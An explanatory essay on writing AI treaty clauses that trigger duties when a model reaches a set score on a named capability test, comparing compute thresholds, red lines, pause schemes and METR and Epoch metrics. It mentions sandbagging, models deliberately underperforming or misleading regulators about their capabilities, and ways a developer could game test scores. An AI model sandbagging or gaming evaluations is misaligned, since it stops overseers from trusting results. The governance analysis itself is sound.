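# Fixed AI Test Scores as Treaty Triggers

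## What a score trigger is and why a treaty would use one

A score trigger is a treaty clause that imposes a specific duty when an AI model reaches a set score on a named test. The duty could be pausing training, getting a licence or undergoing an inspection. Several proposals for international control of AI include similar clauses. States that distrust one another may prefer to argue once about the score rather than about every new model.

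A score trigger is a type of threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a value, fixed in advance, above which a model needs extra safety measures. Thresholds can be based on estimated risk, a model's capabilities, or the amount of computing used to train it. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), thresholds written specifically for AI relied mainly on computing up to January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. A score trigger is based instead on what the finished or half-finished model can do.

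### One clause in six parts

Suppose a treaty contains this clause: "No party shall allow further training of a model that scores 60% or more on Test T, unless the council approves." In this invented example, Test T is a set of 200 computer-security tasks, so a model reaches 60% by solving 120 of them.

The sentence supplies only three of the six parts a working clause needs: a test, a score and a duty. It leaves open how to run the test, who should run it, and who may later change any of these parts.

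1. The test. A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, run under stated conditions. Test T is also a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A treaty could instead name a capability index (one number computed from a model's results on many benchmarks) or a time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time). The test designer is whoever writes, scores, maintains and replaces the test. In a held-out test the designer keeps the tasks secret from developers, partly to prevent contamination, the presence of test tasks or answers in a model's training data.

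2. The trigger level. This is the score at which the duty begins, here 60%. It is useful only while the test still separates one model from another. At saturation, leading models all score so near the top that it no longer does.

3. The running conditions. A model's score depends on elicitation: the prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers use to bring out what it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and what the model could do with better elicitation. Sixty per cent with one attempt per task and sixty per cent with a hundred attempts are different trigger levels, even if the treaty prints the same figure.

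4. Who runs it. The candidates include the developer, a private auditor, a national institute and the treaty agency itself. Developers know their own models best, but as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note in their review of treaty proposals, they also have a conflict of interest when the result could count against their product. They might train toward the test, which means shaping a model to change its score on the tested tasks more than its underlying ability. Sandbagging, deliberate underperformance on a test, can come from the developer or from the model itself.

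5. The duty that follows. In the example it is a halt that only the council, the body of state representatives that votes, can lift. A lighter duty might require the developer to send the secretariat, the agency's permanent expert staff, a safety case: a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use.

6. Who may change any of these. The update clause says who may change the test or the trigger level, and how. The running conditions need the same treatment, since a change to them can move a model's score without touching the test.

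With the gaps filled, the example reads: "No party shall allow further training of a model that scores 60% or more on Test T, run by the secretariat under the conditions in Annex A, unless the council approves. The council may amend the test, the level and the annex by a two-thirds vote."

### A rule now or a judgement later

The drafters could instead have written, "No party shall allow further training of a dangerously capable model, unless the council approves." That version would not need Test T or an annex, but somebody would have to decide, model by model, what "dangerously capable" means.

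Lawyers call the first version a rule and the second a standard. Kaplow's economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. A rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets it afterwards, when an adjudicator looks at what they did. Kaplow separates this from how detailed a law is. A score trigger with a forty-page annex on running conditions is complicated, but it is still a rule because the drafters settled its content beforehand.

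Rules typically take more work to create, while standards tend to take more work to use, both for the people who must figure out how to behave and for whoever later judges them. Which takes less work overall therefore depends on the number of cases. If agreeing on Test T takes twenty months more work than agreeing on the phrase "dangerously capable", and judging a model under the phrase takes two months more than running the test, the two approaches take equal work at ten models, and the test takes less after that.

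By that reasoning, frontier AI is not obviously suited to a rule. Few developers build the most capable models, so the work of drafting a rule would cover few cases, and much of it would have to be repeated each time an outdated test was replaced. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) favors case-by-case argument for related reasons: the industry changes quickly, regulators understand it poorly, and the few developers have much of the expertise and can afford the paperwork. It also leaves room for later rules, since regulators could learn from safety cases which practices work, then write those into precise requirements for future systems of similar capability.

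That reasoning fits a regulator with authority over companies. Between rival states, staff time matters much less than the risk of a dispute, since each judgement could start one over whose model has to stop. This risk is probably the best economic argument for a rule in a treaty, and the argument's strength depends on how much the parties distrust each other.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, uses both a numerical rule and a standard. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector can safely check for that, so the draft presumes that unauthorised development that breaks its numerical limits on training is an attempt to build superintelligence.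 The draft also sets a standard for halting training runs. Its technical body may halt a run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the halt lasts until that body deems it safe to continue. A score trigger would replace "worrisome" with a specific test score.

### What states would gain from a fixed score

Arms control treaties have long used numerical limits. Scher and colleagues point out that such limits prevent disputes over the meaning of qualitative language. They cite the 1922 Washington treaty, which limited the displacement of warships; the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons; and the 1991 START treaty, which held each side to 6,000 deployed warheads. These precedents support the use of numbers more strongly than the use of test scores, because a warship has a displacement however well it is measured, while a model's score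 on Test T depends partly on the model and partly on Annex A.

A fixed score also limits the discretion of the agency's staff. An official who must apply the 60% line cannot favor a powerful state's model over a weak state's, so governments have less to gain from pressuring that official. Some states may need this assurance before they join. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers leaving such decisions to a council of experts, but expects governments to object. A government might weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious overall, and would then see the council's decisions as a loss of sovereignty. Finke is discussing when to relax restrictions, but the concern applies equally to starting them. A fixed score may still leave discretion with whoever designs the test.

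A fixed score helps developers know in advance whether the trigger will apply to them. In Kaplow's analysis, people are more likely to obey a law when they can find out cheaply, before acting, how it applies to them. A company whose unfinished model scores 45% on Test T knows it is approaching the trigger and can prepare for the council while training continues. The same knowledge also helps a company that wants to stop just below the trigger, at 59%. Finke expects firms with money at stake to try to meet a treaty's conditions regardless of the intent behind them.

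Setting the score in advance also helps because, once a model exists, its home state has a reason to deny that it is "dangerously capable," especially if a rival's model is close behind. States that agree on 60% years earlier don't know whose model will reach it first, which makes an even-handed threshold easier to accept.

The commitment may not hold firmly, because most of the arms control treaties in Finke's survey let a party withdraw after giving notice. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Where no state can physically stop another's AI development, Finke expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations. A numerical threshold helps here because other governments can recognise a breach of "60% on Test T" more easily than a breach of "dangerously capable".

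### Two kinds of error

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes that most risks vary continuously. A threshold divides them at a single point. Training may continue for a model that solves 119 of the 200 tasks in Test T but must stop for one that solves 120, though nobody believes that solving one more task makes a model dangerous.

A false trigger occurs when a harmless model reaches the level. Its developer loses time and money, and the public loses the model's benefits. A missed trigger occurs when a dangerous model stays below the level and so goes unrestricted. Legal writers call a rule overinclusive when it leads to the first kind of error and underinclusive when it leads to the second.

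Specialists disagree about which error a capability test is more prone to. The researcher Luca Righetti, as reported by Scholefield and colleagues, holds that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that a model that passes need not be dangerous. A model that can answer biology questions, for example, may be unable to help a novice make a weapon. On that view, false triggers are the usual problem. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, stress the opposite problem. They argue that it is difficult to prove that a model lacks a capability, so tests may produce many false negatives. The two positions are compatible if Righetti's applies only when capable testers have tried hard to raise the score, since a low score is otherwise weak evidence for a council that the model is safe.

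A score trigger can miss a dangerous model because the test doesn't measure the relevant danger. Test T covers computer security, so a model whose danger lies in biology could score below the trigger level wherever it is set. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rejects capability tests as the main trigger for a pause because nobody can write a test for a failure that nobody has foreseen. It proposes using broad tests to show when a limit on computing needs tightening.

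For dangers the test covers, raising the trigger score reduces false triggers but increases missed ones. Let F be the harm from imposing the duty on a harmless model and M the harm from failing to impose it on a dangerous one. If a model with a given score has probability p of being dangerous, imposing the duty carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and not imposing it carries p × M. The two are equal when p = F / (F + M), and the duty is worth imposing when p is higher. If a missed trigger is 99 times as harmful as a false one, the duty should begin at the score where one model in a hundred is dangerous.

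Nobody has good figures for p or M, but the formula shows why states should negotiate the trigger score and the resulting duty together. A needless inspection does little harm, so states can attach inspections to a low score. A needless ban on further training does a lot of harm, so it should require a higher one. States will differ over the score because the country that hosts the leading developer bears most of F, while every country shares in M.

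### How a score differs from a compute threshold

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of computing operations used for training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in AI training). In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, and multiplying by the number of chips gives the total. A developer can calculate this total before training starts, and outsiders such as the company that rents out the chips can check it.

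A model has to exist before it can be scored. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer limits based on what a trained system can do, but they settle for limits on computing because no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities in advance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) accepts the same trade-off, calling compute thresholds an unreliable proxy for risk, but one that is easy to measure and known long before any harm.

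A cap on training compute is an unreliable limit on ability because it measures an input. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year, on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, after two years under an unchanged cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Improvements made after the main training run can add to this, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they match a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. A trigger level of 60% on the same 200 tasks does not loosen in this way, because it measures the ability itself, however the developer achieved it.

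Test scores track the danger more closely than training compute does, but they are more expensive to obtain and less certain. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) ranks training compute, benchmarks and dedicated tests of dangerous capabilities from lowest to highest in both fidelity and cost. Finke thinks capability limits could capture the risks without any proxy, but finds that nobody has yet specified capability levels that hold up against attempts to evade them. A treaty could also use both measures. Heim and Koessler would use compute to pick out the models that deserve attention and capability tests to help decide what to require of them, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that joint thresholds could improve on either measure alone.

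A treaty that relies on the score responds late. Testers can shorten the delay by examining intermediate versions during training, but by the time a version scores 60% on Test T, a model with that ability already exists and someone could copy or steal it. The duty in the example only stops further training. If the model is already capable of serious harm, Scher and colleagues warn, governments also have to control how people run it, which takes more invasive measures than a limit on training.

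## Which proposals tie international duties to test results

Few proposals for international control of AI use a fixed test score to trigger duties. Most either set a threshold for training compute or describe a dangerous ability in words and leave someone to judge whether a model has it. The proposals differ in how much they fix in advance and in who decides the rest.

### Red lines and warning signs

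The loosest wording comes from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). IDAIS, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, is a multinational initiative. Under its five red lines, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
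- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

None of the five lines includes a test or a figure. "Serious financial losses" could mean a million dollars or a billion. The line on power concerns what a system does rather than what it can do, so a capability evaluation alone couldn't show whether a system had crossed it. The line on deception matters most to a treaty that relies on tests, because a model able to mislead regulators in this way could also make its results on the other four unreliable.

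IDAIS would have national regulators adopt globally aligned requirements. An international audit would check each country's rules, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. The statement also calls for multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms, but doesn't specify whether they or the national regulators would decide that a model had crossed a line. IDAIS wants governments to register models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds", but doesn't specify the levels.

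Developers must convincingly show that their models will not cross a line. A score trigger reverses this burden of proof. Under the clause on Test T, a developer may continue training a model that scores 59% even if nobody has shown that it is safe.

A red line also comes too late if nobody acts until a model crosses it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree on early warning indicators instead. If the indicators showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause before any model reached it. Her examples include rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, fast progress toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and unusual increases in computing use.

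"Rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" describe change, which a treaty could quantify. A clause might start the duty when the best score on Test T rises by 20 points within six months, whatever its level. That would give earlier warning than a fixed threshold of 60% if scores were climbing quickly. But Wagman's condition compares capabilities with safeguards, so the parties would also need a measure of safeguards and would have to accept each other's measurements of both. She thinks independent evaluators inside companies could be part of the system, but that they solve the problem only within a lab and not between strategic rivals.

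### Tests without a pass mark

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), from the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a more detailed procedure with five steps.

1. Someone tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If the model "fails", its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause their own work on similar models.
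4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only once certain safety thresholds are reached.

"Fails" here means that the model showed the dangerous ability. Righetti uses the word to mean the opposite, that the model could not do the task. The wording "scores 60% or more" would be clearer in a treaty.

Who decides whether to pause depends on which of four versions developers or governments adopt. In the first, which is purely voluntary, each developer decides for itself under public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves on the conditions for a pause. In the third, a single auditor does the testing, and all its clients agree to stop if any client's model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both tests and pauses, which would probably involve a supervisory authority.

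None of the four versions sets a trigger level. Alaga and Schuett call the danger threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme, but leave it open. They want it to be very high because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want to avoid missing a dangerous model. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that leading developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". This is weak evidence of agreement on a trigger, since each respondent could interpret "sufficiently" differently.

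The collective pause can also make a false trigger more harmful. In the earlier example, a missed trigger did 99 times as much harm as a false one, so the duty was worth imposing once one model in a hundred was dangerous. Suppose a false trigger now idles five developers instead of one and does five times the harm. The break-even probability rises from 1% to 5/(5 + 99), or about 4.8%. The true figure may be lower because the other developers' models may also be dangerous, in which case pausing them prevents harm.

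Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, comes closer to describing the test itself. He is writing about if-then commitments: if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays its work if they are not. He calls the capability a tripwire, and suggests six:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
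- helping a moderately resourced state deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- dramatically improving such a state's cyber operations
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities
- automating or dramatically accelerating research on AI itself

Karnofsky chose his list by looking for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Those figures measure harm to society, so a treaty drafter would still need to work out what test result corresponds to them.

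Karnofsky proposes "limit evals" for that purpose. These are the hardest tests of a capability that could, in principle, be run and used for decisions within a year or so. For the first tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, so testers would also build cheaper ones, each covering something a model must be able to do to pass the limit eval. A model that does badly on a cheaper test would almost certainly fail the limit eval, but doing well is only weak evidence that it would pass. A model that passes the limit eval might still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but no practical test could show this, so Karnofsky argues that people should act as if the model probably has the ability.

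According to Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti similarly recommends imagining a test that would unambiguously persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI could create a bioweapon, and then "thinking backwards" to a practical one. A treaty could use such a pair of tests by attaching a light duty to the more practical one. A model that reached 60% on Test T would have to take the limit eval, and only the limit eval result could halt its training.

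Karnofsky sets aside the question of enforcement. When he wrote, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced plans to have one. Under such a framework, the company decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold, and the wording left plenty of room for interpretation. For example, one of OpenAI's risk categories depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training.

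### Safety institutes as judges

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold, choose how to calculate it and revise it over time. Public bodies such as the institutes would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development, with deeper access than an ordinary user has. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its development paused. The institutes could also demand safety cases showing that risks stay below quantified levels.

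The proposal names no test, trigger level or compute figure. It is a standard, as the first section defined the word, and it specifies who judges. Scholefield and colleagues leave so much open because nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and changing the wording of a prompt can significantly change a result. The United Kingdom's institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

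An institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, because those tests require deep access and security clearance. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect that institutes would need to recognise one another's results. In practice, an American institute would assess American models and Chinese institutions would assess Chinese ones. China had no official national institute in early 2025, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. Mutual recognition is a weak point because states that distrust one another would have little reason to accept each other's findings of "acceptable risk". A named test and score would at least give them something definite to check.

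### A named index without a trigger level

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, set out options for American regulation. They also consider these options promising for an international agreement, with some differences. One option does include a metric, the share of computing power that companies devote to particular uses. Companies would have to use a minimum share for serving outside customers, perhaps 70%, and another for safety research whose code and outputs they publish, perhaps 25%. That would leave 5% for everything else, including training more capable models in private.

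Government would measure what frontier models can do and adjust the two minimums to match. Lifland and colleagues suggest using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number, ideally with some private benchmarks added to make it harder to game. Their outline doesn't tie specific index values to specific changes in the minimums, so if the index jumped, officials would have a reason to raise the 70% minimum but would have to decide by how much.

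Another of their options, by contrast, uses a numerical limit without a test. Regulators would set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and independent assessors would judge whether a company stayed below it. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal regime if governments could run it well, but they admit that risk assessment is subjective, which makes the regime less robust to a malicious or incompetent government.

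A cap on the capability of models that companies may use to automate AI research sounds most like a score trigger, but its proposers' best guess at a workable version limits the models' age instead. A company could use only models that finished training at least some number of months earlier, perhaps nine. An auditor can check a date much more easily than a capability, but the cap rises as fast as the models improve. If a model capable of dangerous research finishes training in January, the company may use it in October.

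### A waiting period for "significantly greater capabilities"

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation that includes a similar delay. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A company that develops a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to enhance the capabilities of later models. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

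The clause sets the waiting period in days but doesn't specify how much more capable a model must be to trigger it, which earlier model to compare it with, or on what test. Suppose the best existing model scores 60% on Test T and a company finishes one that scores 63%. If three points are not "significant", the company can use the new model at once. If it then makes four more three-point gains, comparing each model only with the one before, it reaches 75% without ever waiting. A drafter could prevent this by requiring companies to compare every new model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

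The clause's effect depends on how people read the phrase. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. He assumes, "generously" in his words, that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. The delay would presumably be shorter if the wait applied only to large jumps.

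Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the delay could grow over time. The wording of Anthropic's commitment is slightly different. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who thinks the offer hopelessly inadequate, quotes it as covering "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". That at least implies a comparison with the best models so far, though these could be Anthropic's own or the whole industry's. While the commitment stays voluntary, Anthropic decides which comparison applies.

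Amodei also wants government to be able to block releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, through a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements, given the state of risk-assessment science. A score trigger is one way to try to avoid such judgements, but Amodei's outline of this power does not use one.

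He would also require companies to admit evaluators with roughly an employee's access. By his account, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, called for similar steps across the industry. Evaluators with that access would be well placed to run Test T and notice if a company had tampered with it. But requiring access doesn't set the test result at which a model should be stopped.

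### Numbers for computing instead

When drafters set a numerical threshold, it is usually for computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals on verifying and enforcing international AI agreements. The four that state thresholds are the drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The other four focus on verification methods and leave the threshold open. The four stated limits on total training compute, in FLOP, are as follows.

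| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none stated | 10²⁵ |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

The highest proposed threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest, so drafters who agree on a unit are still far from agreeing on a level. Even one author's figures can differ widely. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil proposed a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP in 2023. That is one ten-thousandth of the licensing threshold in *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti co-wrote.

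Scholefield and colleagues also describe proposals that don't rely on computing alone. Cass-Beggs and others describe two levels of risk in words. Above "tolerable" risk, an international joint laboratory would develop the models, and above "unacceptable" risk, nobody could develop them until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. PauseAI, a campaign group, supplements a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with two other measures, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4", an OpenAI model from 2023. For the capability measure, the developer must judge what a model will be able to do before training it. PauseAI notes that capabilities are hard to predict and that this measure may be hard to enforce.

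No threshold in either review is a set score on a named test. Both reviews have limits as evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten cover agreements that rely on controlling hardware, so compute figures were bound to dominate their table, and a condensed review can miss a score in a proposal's details. But the other proposals described above don't set a score either, so anyone drafting the clause on Test T has very little existing text to copy. The proposal that names an index for government to follow sets no trigger level for it, and those that describe dangerous abilities leave the pass mark to somebody's judgement.

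The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and above 10²³ for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. These compute limits still depend on judgements about capability, because Scher and colleagues chose them partly by informally assessing what existing models could do. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP had so far appeared innocuous, while 10²⁴ was slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴. The draft also provides for testing models from the monitored range, partly so that its technical body can use the results to adjust the thresholds.

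Capability also matters because the technical body can halt a run that shows "worrisome" signs, which it can look for in saved versions of the model. But each member of the draft's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can veto the technical body's decisions. As worded, either state could overturn an order to halt a run by one of its own companies. Each state still has some protection at the start, because inspectors from both countries must approve a monitored run in writing before it begins.

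The clause on Test T has a different default. Work on a model that reaches 60% must stop unless the council approves, so a state that wants its company to continue has to win votes. In a council of two rivals who must agree, the default could decide most cases.

### Starting a duty and ending one

The clauses so far begin or tighten a duty. A treaty also needs a way to end or relax one, and several proposals set separate conditions for this. Alaga and Schuett would let developers resume work once they reached safety thresholds, though the proposal leaves these as open as the threshold for pausing. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions after alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) has built a track record of solved problems over several years. Amodei's waiting period needs no such condition because it expires on its own.

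Older treaties offer little guidance on when restrictions should end. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that listed specific criteria for ending the treaty itself. Their exit provisions mostly cover states that want to leave early. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends a fixed period of restriction, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. A date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the period preparing to train larger models as soon as it ends.

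A capability score is better suited to triggering a duty than to ending one. A score of 60% on Test T can show that a model can do something dangerous. To relax the duty, the parties need evidence that such a model is now safe to develop, which a test of computer-security skills cannot provide. The developer's incentive also changes, from scoring low on a test that would stop it to scoring high on a test that would let it continue.

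If nobody can produce a reliable test result, a model stays unrestricted under a trigger that starts a duty but restricted under one that ends a duty. A cautious state might therefore be more willing to accept a rough test for ending restrictions than for starting them, provided the test's errors mostly kept the restrictions in place.

Finke ranks accuracy as the most important quality in a condition for relaxing limits, followed by the preservation of sovereignty and then ease of verification, which he notes generally trades off against accuracy. This ranking weighs against using a fixed score, because the case for a score trigger rests largely on verification. That case is stronger when a duty starts, because the parties then need to agree quickly that a rival's model has to stop. The clause on Test T provides one way out of the duty, which is the council's approval. If the parties want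 another way out, they will have to name a different test for it.

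## Choosing the test and setting the score

Test T is hypothetical, so a drafter has to replace it with a real measure. The main candidates are a single benchmark, a time horizon, a capability index, and a trial of how much a model helps novices. Each produces a different kind of number, and the wording of the clause has to fit the kind used.

| Measure | What the number means | Main cost | Possible wording |
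|---|---|---|---|
| Single benchmark | Share of a fixed set of tasks that the model solves | Writing good tasks | "scores 60% or more on Test T, version 1" |
| Time horizon | Human time for tasks that the model completes half the time | Paying skilled people to do the tasks first | "has a 50% time horizon of 8 hours or more on Suite S, version 1" |
| Capability index | Position on a scale fitted to many benchmarks | Little, if the benchmark results already exist | "has an index value of 160 or more, computed with the data and code in Annex B" |
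| Novice trial | How much more often people succeed with the model than without it | Months of supervised work | "at least doubles novices' success rate in the trial in Annex C" |

### A single benchmark

A benchmark in a dangerous field is the closest real equivalent to Test T. Anyone can understand a score such as "60% of the tasks", and a finished test is fairly cheap to run. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of questions about how to fix problems in virology laboratories. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research non-profit in California that evaluates AI models.

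The comparison depends on how the experts took the test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which the expert or model picks out every true statement from a list of four to ten. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues. With a day and a colleague's help, they would probably have done better, and fewer would have lost to o3. A clause that took effect when a model "outperforms most experts" would leave room for argument about the conditions under which the experts should be tested. A drafter can use the expert comparison to choose a score, then put only that score in the treaty.

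A high score on such a test also does not show that a model would lead to harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that these benchmarks cover factual knowledge and short tasks on a screen. They do not measure the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires.

### A time horizon

To measure a time horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the set has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead. The model being tested then attempts every task several times, which takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks per model, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons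 of Frontier AI Models*.

METR then fits a curve to the results, which METR (2026) sets out in an analysis of its modelling assumptions. In a slightly rearranged form it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon), and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 8 hours and β is 0.5, that comes to 8 × 1/16, or half an hour. Both figures describe the same model, so the clause has to state the success rate.

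Suppose the trigger level is a 50% horizon of 8 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) stresses those error bars in a note on the method's limits. The estimate for the model's successor, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Both intervals include 8 hours, so METR's data could not firmly place either model above or below the trigger level.

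The choice of tasks could also have determined whether the score reached the trigger level. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is below the trigger level. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

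One of METR's checks shows that a model's score can fall when the model improves. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and for a strong model a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task. A developer could therefore get under a 10-hour trigger by making its model more reliable on very easy tasks. Using one value of β for all models would give them the same slope, and METR found that this version also best predicted results on unseen tasks. A treaty should specify how the curve is fitted as well as which tasks are used.

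A time horizon measures some dangers fairly directly. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a long horizon bears on whether a model could automate AI research or carry out a long cyber operation. It is poor evidence about biology. When METR applied the method to visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. METR also warned that its mid-2026 task set was unreliable above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours in early 2026, so a treaty trigger set at 8 hours now would probably cover the leading models from the start.

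### A capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Lifland and colleagues suggested that governments follow, comes from the research group Epoch AI. It works rather like a chess rating. Each model has an ability and each benchmark has a difficulty, and the gap between them predicts the score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

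Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together from published scores. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable values, as long as other models' results connect the tests. Because the index reuses existing results, it costs very little to produce.

The scores alone cannot fix the scale. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves each gap unchanged, while doubling every C and D and halving every α gives the same predictions. Epoch AI therefore pins down two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places the rest by their distance from those two:

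index = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

If the raw abilities of the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, were 1.8 and 2.6, a model at 2.2 would get 140 and a model at 3.0 would get 160. Until somebody connects a score of 160 to a danger, a trigger at that level means only that a model is half as far beyond GPT-5 as GPT-5 is beyond Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

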